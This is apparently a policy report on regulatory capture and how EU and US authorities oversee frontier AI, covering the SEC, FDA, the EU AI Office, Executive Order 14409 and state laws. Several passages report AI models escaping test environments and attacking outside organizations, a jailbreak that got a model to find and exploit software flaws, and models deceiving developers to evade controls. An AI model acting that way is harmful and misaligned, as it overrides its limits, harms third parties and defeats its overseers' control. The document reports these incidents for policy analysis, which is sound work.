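Officials who hope to work for an industry may go easy on it, or they may be tougher on it because law firms that defend companies want to hire people who have won difficult cases. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) tested both possibilities in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* The published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, covers 336 SEC lawyers and 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About a third of the lawyers left for private law firms, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*.

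SEC lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. According to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012), which draws on an early version of the study, they were more likely to refer cases for criminal prosecution or to name a chief executive as a defendant. Overall, deHaan and colleagues concluded that the prospect of a private job encourages vigorous enforcement, though they also found some evidence of lawyers easing off.

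Law firms may have hired people who were already aggressive, in which case the prospect of a job changed nobody's behavior. The sample also leaves out cases the SEC never brought. An official who wanted to please a future employer could more easily drop a doubtful investigation than lose a lawsuit in public.

*The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) examined a more routine kind of decision and found an advantage for companies that hired former officials. SEC staff send a comment letter when they have questions about a company's filings. Companies that used former SEC lawyers to respond had about 32 percent lower odds of amending the filing than those that used other lawyers. Their share returns after the letter, adjusted for normal returns, were also 3.9 percentage points higher. Lawyers who had recently left the SEC accounted for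 the results.

The researchers attribute this to the lawyers' familiarity with former colleagues. Lawyers who left the SEC recently also know best what its staff currently care about, so they may write better answers without receiving any favors. A filing that needs no amendment is good for the public if it was accurate all along. Even so, this finding is more relevant here than the one about tough trial lawyers, because the ordinary work through which agencies build up criteria is more like an exchange of letters with staff than a fraud trial.

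Career patterns might influence officials even if nobody trades favors. An article in ProMarket reports that the SEC's enforcement lawyers rarely come from, or leave for, firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders. None of the enforcement division's upper or middle managers in January 2020 had worked for such firms. The article suggests this may be cultural capture, but it may also reflect where the jobs are. The figures do not show whether lawyers with a different background would have decided cases differently. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) called the research on whether departing staff weaken the SEC inconclusive, which still seems right for enforcement.

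### Faster review for breakthrough devices

The FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program openly gives companies an advantage. The agency can ask for less clinical evidence before sale and let companies complete some of their studies afterward (Johnson 2026, *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?*). The FDA started a similar program through guidance in 2015, and Congress put it into law the next year. By August 2025, nearly 1,200 products had received the breakthrough designation, and at least 160 were on the market. In 2024, designated products made up 42 of the 120 novel devices the FDA authorized.

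Companies benefit, but so may patients who have no good treatment. As in Carpenter's model, an agency that responds to those patients would speed up its reviews even without pressure from industry. Johnson's objection is about how the program distributes risk and does not depend on capture. By late 2024, the FDA had recorded at least one recall in its most serious category, involving at least one nonfatal injury. One recall is little evidence of whether lighter review makes devices more dangerous. Researchers would have to compare breakthrough devices with similar ones that went through the normal process.

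Johnson objects most strongly to combining lighter review with protection from lawsuits. Federal law blocks many injury claims over high-risk devices that the FDA has approved. Some breakthrough devices will probably have this protection, so they could face less scrutiny from both the agency and the courts. Rogers's work makes the concern more plausible, because it suggests that the threat of lawsuits can make devices safer. If companies had deliberately brought about both the lighter review and the legal protection, against patients' interests, it would be a good example of corrosive capture.

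### How AI companies influence policy

Capture is more likely with AI because, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few firms control much of the money and equipment. Officials who recognize their own ignorance turn to those firms for advice.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 to learn how this influence works. The experts came from government, universities, research organizations and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None of the people they contacted worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

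| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by promoting the industry's own safety practices as the model for regulation | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influencing academics, through funding or access to computing power | 10 |
| Choosing what information to release or withhold | 9 |
| Using the prestige of technical experts and executives | 7 |
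| Influencing the news media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US AI policy, although many worried about the industry's influence. They feared weak regulation, or none, more than strict rules that would keep out competitors. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. The warning in *Law Proofing the Future* that hasty regulation invites capture is incomplete, because companies can also use their influence to prevent regulation.

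The table counts what the experts mentioned, not how much any method changed policy. The experts also disagree about what the public interest is, which makes it hard to show that policy has departed from it. In the 17 interviews, they named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm had wide support. Governments had barely begun to enforce AI laws in early 2024, so the interviews are more informative about how laws are made than about the decisions regulators make under them.

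In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted methods of capture into 27 types and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of which were from Reuters. The most common categories were influencing public debate and evading existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, or disputing their meaning. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape or harms the national interest.

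Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency but acknowledge that their study does not measure how common it is. Journalists are more likely to report a dispute than an uneventful meeting, so counts from news stories cannot show how often capture occurs. Some of the instances they list would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test. A company that breaks copyright law has not captured the copyright regulator unless it also changes what the regulator does. The list is more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for.

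### Safeguards and their effects

Carpenter and Moss hypothesize that capture can be at least partly prevented. Agencies have used several safeguards against it for years, but there is little direct evidence of how well they work.

Published reasons let outsiders check whether an agency treats similar companies alike, but they are less useful for finding out who influenced a decision. Tran and colleagues describe an analysis by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court.

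Outside advisers can challenge a company's account if they can see the evidence. The FDA needed data from confidential applications before it could relax its requirements for soft contact lenses, so outsiders could hardly have told the agency that those requirements were out of date. In AI, advisers may also depend on the companies for research money or computing power, so Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and more technical staff in government.

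Cooling-off periods restrict what officials can do after they leave. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* describes a one-year rule that barred Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement, from personally appearing before the SEC for clients but let him advise colleagues behind the scenes. The study of comment letters suggests that a former official's advantage fades with time, which supports a waiting period. But if the advantage comes from knowledge rather than personal contact, a ban on appearances will not remove it. A strict ban could do harm if deHaan and colleagues are right that the prospect of a private job makes officials work harder.

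Birhane and colleagues favor binding rules for contacts between government and industry, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. An agency that relies on companies for technical data cannot stop meeting them, but it could list its meetings publicly and let critics respond to any resulting general policy without revealing trade secrets.

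None of these measures would remove the advantage that Carpenter describes, since it exists even when officials are impartial. A better test, available to all companies, would reduce that advantage. If each month of testing the breathing pads produced four times as much information, the familiar company would wait 3 months and the newcomer 3.75 months. The gap would shrink from three months to about three weeks.

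## How is the European Union's AI Office giving content to general duties?

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has to work out how well companies must perform their duties on systemic risk under the AI Act.

Article 55 of the Act, which sets out these duties, leaves much to judgment. Providers must evaluate their models with methods that reflect "the state of the art" and mitigate risks that may come from developing, releasing or using them. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity.

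Suppose a developer finds that its new model would help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and adds a filter that stops 99 percent of requests for such help. The developer has mitigated the risk, but the Act does not specify whether missing the other 1 percent is acceptable.

These duties apply to few companies. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Act presumes that a model belongs in the top category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models. Providers of less capable general-purpose models have only the lighter duties in Article 53. They must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Officials can check most of this fairly easily. For example, they can see whether a company has published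 the summary, and the AI Office supplies a template for it.

### The Code of Practice

The main attempt to make the duties specific is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drafted it at the Commission's invitation, with comments from about a thousand participants, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups. The next month, the Commission and a board of member states judged it an adequate way to show compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most capable models.

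The safety chapter turns the duty to mitigate risk into a procedure. A company that signs it must write down how it will find, measure and reduce systemic risks. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must define in advance how much risk it will accept, and report to the AI Office on each model before release. The chapter also sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting incidents, depending on the harm.

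Developers therefore have a set number of days for acting "without undue delay", but no set level of risk that counts as enough to "mitigate". The developer with the virus filter would have to choose its own limit before testing the filter, and defend that choice. Trading firms in the EU set their own caps on order size in much the same way.

Signing the Code is voluntary and does not change a provider's duties. Under Article 55, a provider can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonized standard, meaning an official technical standard written at the Commission's request. Unlike the Code, such a standard would create a legal presumption that a provider following it complies. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the provider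 made under the Code.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed nothing. Meta therefore has to make its own case that its methods are adequate, and officials will probably compare them with the Code. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) already describes the alternative to signing as complying with the Code's three chapters in another way. The Act is worded more broadly than that, and Mätzler's firm represents AI providers before the authorities. Parrillo found that companies in the United States also often treated voluntary guidance as binding.

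### Powers in force since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The table lists the Commission's powers from mildest to most severe. They come from Articles 91 (information), 92 (evaluations), 93 (measures) and 101 (fines).

| Power | When the Commission may use it | What the company faces |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | When it needs the information to assess compliance | A deadline for documents and answers |
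| Evaluation of a model | When the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | A demand for access to the model, including source code |
| Corrective measures | When necessary and appropriate; to order mitigation of a risk, an evaluation must first have raised a serious and substantiated concern | A demand to comply with the lighter duties, or to reduce the risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | When necessary and appropriate | Limits on offering the model, or its removal from the EU market |
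| Fine | When a company has broken the rules or refused an earlier demand, intentionally or negligently | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission does not have to go through these steps in order, and could fine a company for breaking the Act without first evaluating a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of annual turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and €15 million for smaller ones, so a developer with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15 percent of it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

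Article 93 lets the Commission tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative, but oddly does not mention Article 55, on systemic risk. Read literally, it lets officials demand a missing copyright policy immediately but requires them to evaluate a model before they can demand better protection against systemic risk. Withdrawing the model from the market, a much harsher step, does not require an evaluation. The Commission can partly avoid the problem through a structured dialogue, in which a company offers commitments and the Commission makes them binding. As in a settlement with the SEC, the company would help to write the terms.

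The Commission has regulated its own procedures in much more detail than the companies' duties. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets binding rules for evaluations and fining cases. It took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Officials can ask for a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and for any access the company's own staff have. They can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the officials are testing. If they appoint outside experts, they must consider whether those experts had contracts with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months.

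The Commission consulted on a draft of these rules in the spring. Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, welcomed the draft for providing legal certainty. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of computer and internet companies, wanted many changes. The draft gave companies at least 14 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The association asked for four weeks, and the final version allows at least 21 days. The final version also lets companies raise concerns about an expert, though the association had wanted a stronger provision.

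The Commission conceded little on the most important powers. It kept access to model weights but added that access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It also kept interim measures, which let it block a model before opening a case if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and the model appears, on first examination, to breach the Act. CCIA Europe had argued that the Act permits such measures only against AI systems, meaning finished products, not the models inside them. A company could raise this argument again in court, because an implementing regulation cannot give the Commission powers that the Act withholds.

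### From dialogue to questions

In the year before it could enforce the duties, the AI Office held private talks with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The first such cases came within weeks. Mätzler dates the first formal requests for information to August 24, 2026. This fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on August 26 that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on September 1, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

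Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had sent questions about safety and security to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It did not send these questions to every provider, because officials already knew some providers well from the dialogues. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, choosing those that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal inquiries.

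A regulator's questions are weak evidence of what it will require, but they are some of the best evidence developers have. A company that gives outside evaluators no access now knows that officials consider the subject important, but not how much access would be enough.

Incidents that summer made the questions more pressing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organizations. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the first incident from a company's blog post. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to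 get their models under control and added that the Commission could in extreme cases recall a model, which was a threat in Tim Wu's sense. The Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by October 9 the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the attacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews, says officials had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. In November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) described questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It is unclear whether these were the October questions or a further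 round.

The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The duty to evaluate a model requires methods that reflect the state of the art, but if those methods fall behind the models, a company could use the best tests available and still learn too little about its own model.

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

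An investigation would first have to establish whether the Act applies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, so the Commission could argue that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

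Much may depend on which models were involved, because the exclusion protects a model only before its release. It would be little help to a company testing a model it already sold in Europe. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, then the company's flagship. According to Cornelißen, the Commission has declined to comment on which versions are available in the EU. The FDA faced a similar threshold question about software in the 1980s.

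### A study of four responsibilities

Officials are also adding detail to the Code through published research. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), released on October 28, deals with Commitment 8, which requires companies to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk within the company: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. Companies must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

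In a large company, a committee of the board might oversee the risk from a new model, and the executive releasing it might be responsible for managing that risk. A risk officer might monitor the executive, and internal auditors might check the whole arrangement. A start-up with 80 employees may have no auditors, and would want to know whether one person can hold two of the four roles.

The study interprets the commitment much as a court would interpret a statute. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the commitment's purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law, that a burden must be proportionate to its aim and that a provision should have practical effect. It then compares the results with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for the four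 responsibilities.

The study is not legally binding. It interprets a voluntary code, which is only one way of showing compliance with the Act, and the Court of Justice would be free to ignore the study. It also carries less weight than formal guidelines. The Court has held in competition cases that the Commission cannot depart from its own guidelines on fines without giving reasons, but a study does not commit the Commission in that way. The study could still have considerable influence in practice. A compliance officer with a checklist from the Commission's publisher will probably follow it, and an official reviewing a company's framework can use it to decide what to look for. Companies had no opportunity to contest the checklist in a case, as they would have had if the Commission had announced the same points in a decision against one of them.

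### How hard to press

The AI Office has 145 staff, a Commission official told Soares, with 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. Other counts are similar, including Stan's figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The advocacy group Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

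Campaigners want the office to use all its powers. In an open letter in July, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to act "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and that such a small staff should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. In a second open letter in November, which Uuk summarizes, signatories called on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted officials to be able to verify what companies report, such as their test results and use of computing power, because the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations.

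The point about verification is the stronger of the two. NHTSA could tell that Cruise's crash reports were incomplete only because it had other evidence. An AI Office that never evaluates a model would have such evidence only if a whistleblower or victim supplied it. The case for early fines is less clear. A fine for withholding information would enforce a definite duty, but to fine a company for inadequate mitigation, the Commission would have to define adequacy for the first time while punishing the company for falling short of it.

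Industry groups fear unpredictable demands. CCIA Europe warned that blocking a model could disrupt many applications that other companies have built on it, and might not be technically possible for open-source models, which anyone can download. Some of that disruption would fall on European businesses that build on American models. Mistral, which is French, has to meet the same duties as its much larger American competitors. But not all small European companies want a gentler regulator. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, criticized Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack as "silence", and the signatories of the November letter argued that enforcement would benefit European companies.

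Worries about burdens have had more effect on other parts of the Act. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later, but it did not delay the powers over general-purpose models. The EU also faces pressure from Washington. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences.

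The Commission's preference for dialogue suits a small office that still has much to learn from the companies, and dialogue may change their practices sooner than a contested case would. But the talks are confidential. If officials persuade one developer that its limit on biological risk is too loose, its competitors will not learn of it, and neither will anyone who might think the new limit is still too loose. Making a company's commitments binding would at least require a formal decision, which the Commission could publish without the trade secrets.

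## How are United States authorities overseeing frontier AI without a federal statute?

The US Congress has passed no frontier AI law equivalent to the loosely worded statute that the European Commission has to enforce. Federal officials have relied on export-control law, private requests, and an executive order that asks companies to cooperate. California and New York have passed their own laws, and two leading developers have let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

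### What the executive order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. An executive order directs federal agencies, but it cannot place new duties on companies unless a statute already gives the government that power. Section 3 of this order deals with frontier models.

Section 3(a) directs officials to develop a classified test of "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order mentions no other danger, so a model that could help someone grow a virus but was poor at hacking would apparently not be covered.

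The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and then decides which models are covered. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes having federally funded research centers check the assessments. These centers already do classified work and take no money from AI developers. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, adds that a foreign developer may get into trouble in its home country for giving a model to an American intelligence agency.

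Under Section 3(b), officials must design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether a model it is building is covered. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. It could also help choose those partners. The 30 days come before this early release, not the public one. If a developer planned to let a group of banks try a model on October 1, the government could have it from September 1, and the public release might not come until November.

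Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. It also provides that the order gives nobody a right to sue the government, so a developer could not sue merely because officials had ignored the order.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the voluntary review could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find them. The order also provides no new money.

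### What happened to Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

The government can restrict access to AI models without relying on Trump's order. On June 12, ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because US law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

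The department did not disclose its reasons at the time. According to a letter from five senators, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), the department later described the problem as a narrow jailbreak. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens a model's inputs or outputs, to block the technique. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the new safeguards.

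On June 26 the department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "A license is no longer required", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. For eighteen days, the government had required a license to supply an American AI model to foreigners. This did not formally contradict the June order, because the Commerce Department used an existing power of a kind that section 5 leaves unchanged.

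On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

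Other developers can learn little from either case. The SEC at least published its findings about Knight Capital, but the Commerce Department and Anthropic negotiated out of public view. A developer can guess that it should fix a jailbreak quickly, but not how serious a jailbreak has to be before the government restricts a model, or how reliably a new safeguard has to block it. The five senators asked the administration to clarify these thresholds, including how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk.

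The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers toward Chinese models. They reported that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 suspension. That rise may have had other causes, but hospitals and banks that build on American models now have to plan in case they lose access overnight.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, White House staff presented the final version to invited companies, including those three, Meta and Nvidia. The staff did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so attendees have had to work from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

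The public's information comes from people who attended or were briefed afterward. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers models that have state-of-the-art capabilities, pose national security risks, and are closed, meaning that the developer does not let others download them. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios that the definition amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and said that several parts of the administration would review them.

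During the review, according to the same report, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of its unreleased model, which earlier proposals have often overlooked. But the order requires protection against insider risk when the government has a model, so the phrase could equally refer to government employees, and nobody outside the process can check the wording.

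*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source companies were mostly not invited to the meeting. A start-up that missed it and had trained a closed model that is very good at finding software flaws would know from the published order that it may ask the government whether the model is covered. It would not know how good the model has to be to be covered, when the 30 days start, what happens if officials want longer, or how they would protect its trade secrets. Semafor reports that people in the industry worried that such companies would stay out because they knew too little about the framework.

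The framework excludes open models and reportedly says that nothing in it restricts them after release. The exclusion spares their developers a review, but some developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has examined. It also applies to the Chinese open models that worry US officials most.

The White House has not fully explained why it is keeping the framework private, and it did not answer when Semafor asked. The closest thing to an explanation is an official's comment to Axios that the government does not have to "broadcast" something to everyone merely because it is unclassified. Yet at the August meeting, officials told companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework.

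There are good reasons to classify the cyber test, as the order does. If developers knew the exact tasks, they could train a model to fail them, and foreign governments would learn which attacks most concern the NSA. These reasons don't justify hiding the timetable or the rules on confidentiality. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long published their thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. For AI, De Mooy suggests publishing a rough screen based on computing power or capability, so that developers know in advance whether to expect a review. De Mooy acknowledges that computing power is a poor measure of danger, since a company can stay just below a threshold or improve a model cheaply after its main training.

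In September, 28 organizations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the AI framework. In the letter, which ARI (2026) released, they accepted that the government may need to withhold some portions. The signatories included the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the free-market R Street Institute. Two Democratic senators then asked the administration about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including whether companies may share covered models with foreign governments.

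### Is it licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". It says that no single step created a licensing system, but that together the steps gave the president control over which models companies may release, when, and to whom. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing the government shut down a competitor's models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes technology regulation, told Semafor that the administration was devising a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden.

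The Center for American Progress is most concerned about political abuse. Secret criteria would let officials favor a friendly company or make political demands about what a model says, and the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's work for the Pentagon. The Center does not allege that such abuse has happened with any release, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

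The part of the charge about pressure on companies is persuasive. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). A developer that saw the Fable shutdown has even more reason to go along with the framework than the companies Parrillo interviewed had to follow nonbinding guidance.

There is less evidence that the government punishes developers for refusing to take part. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic over a jailbreak before the voluntary framework existed, so it could not have been punishing Anthropic for refusing to join. No developer is publicly known to have suffered for refusing a review, so it remains uncertain how voluntary the framework is.

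In some ways, an ordinary licensing system would be better for companies than the voluntary framework. When the FDA reviews a device, the maker can read the statute, the agency has to give reasons for a refusal, and a court can set the decision aside. The voluntary framework has no published grounds for decisions and no known route of appeal. De Mooy would let a company release its model after the 30-day review unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why.

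### The Commerce Department stops publishing its tests

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. It tests models under agreements with their developers and has no power to approve or block a model. The institute's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

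De Mooy writes that days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI has continued testing, as its review of Anthropic's new safeguards shows, but outsiders have lost one of the few sources of government evidence about what the models can do.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements did not require publication either. Officials could therefore always choose whether to publish CAISI's reports. The loss of those reports matters more now that the NSA's test is classified. If the government still published an assessment, researchers could at least ask why a model that looked ordinary in it had triggered restrictions under the classified test.

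De Mooy recommends publishing yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Publishing these figures would not help anyone attack a computer network.

### The laws in California and New York

The most specific binding duties in the United States come from two state laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027.

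| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Broadly the same |
| What they must publish | A framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model | Information about their safety protocols |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
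| State body that oversees reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the developer's control.

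The law does not say how much of this risk a company may accept. Each developer sets its own thresholds and explains how it uses "industry-consensus best practices", a term the law does not define. It must then follow what it has written. The EU's Code of Practice works similarly. A company with a vague framework is therefore harder to sue than one with a precise framework, even if the second company is more careful.

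In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI disputed the accusation, saying its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under the law, so the accusation did not by itself start a case.

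SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. It covers theft or loss of control of a model if somebody dies or is injured, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to evade controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems in July, they injured nobody. Axios reports that the state laws do not cover the incident, and that the secret federal framework has no process for reporting such incidents publicly. By comparison, NHTSA's order on crashes covers a crash without injuries if an airbag deploys.

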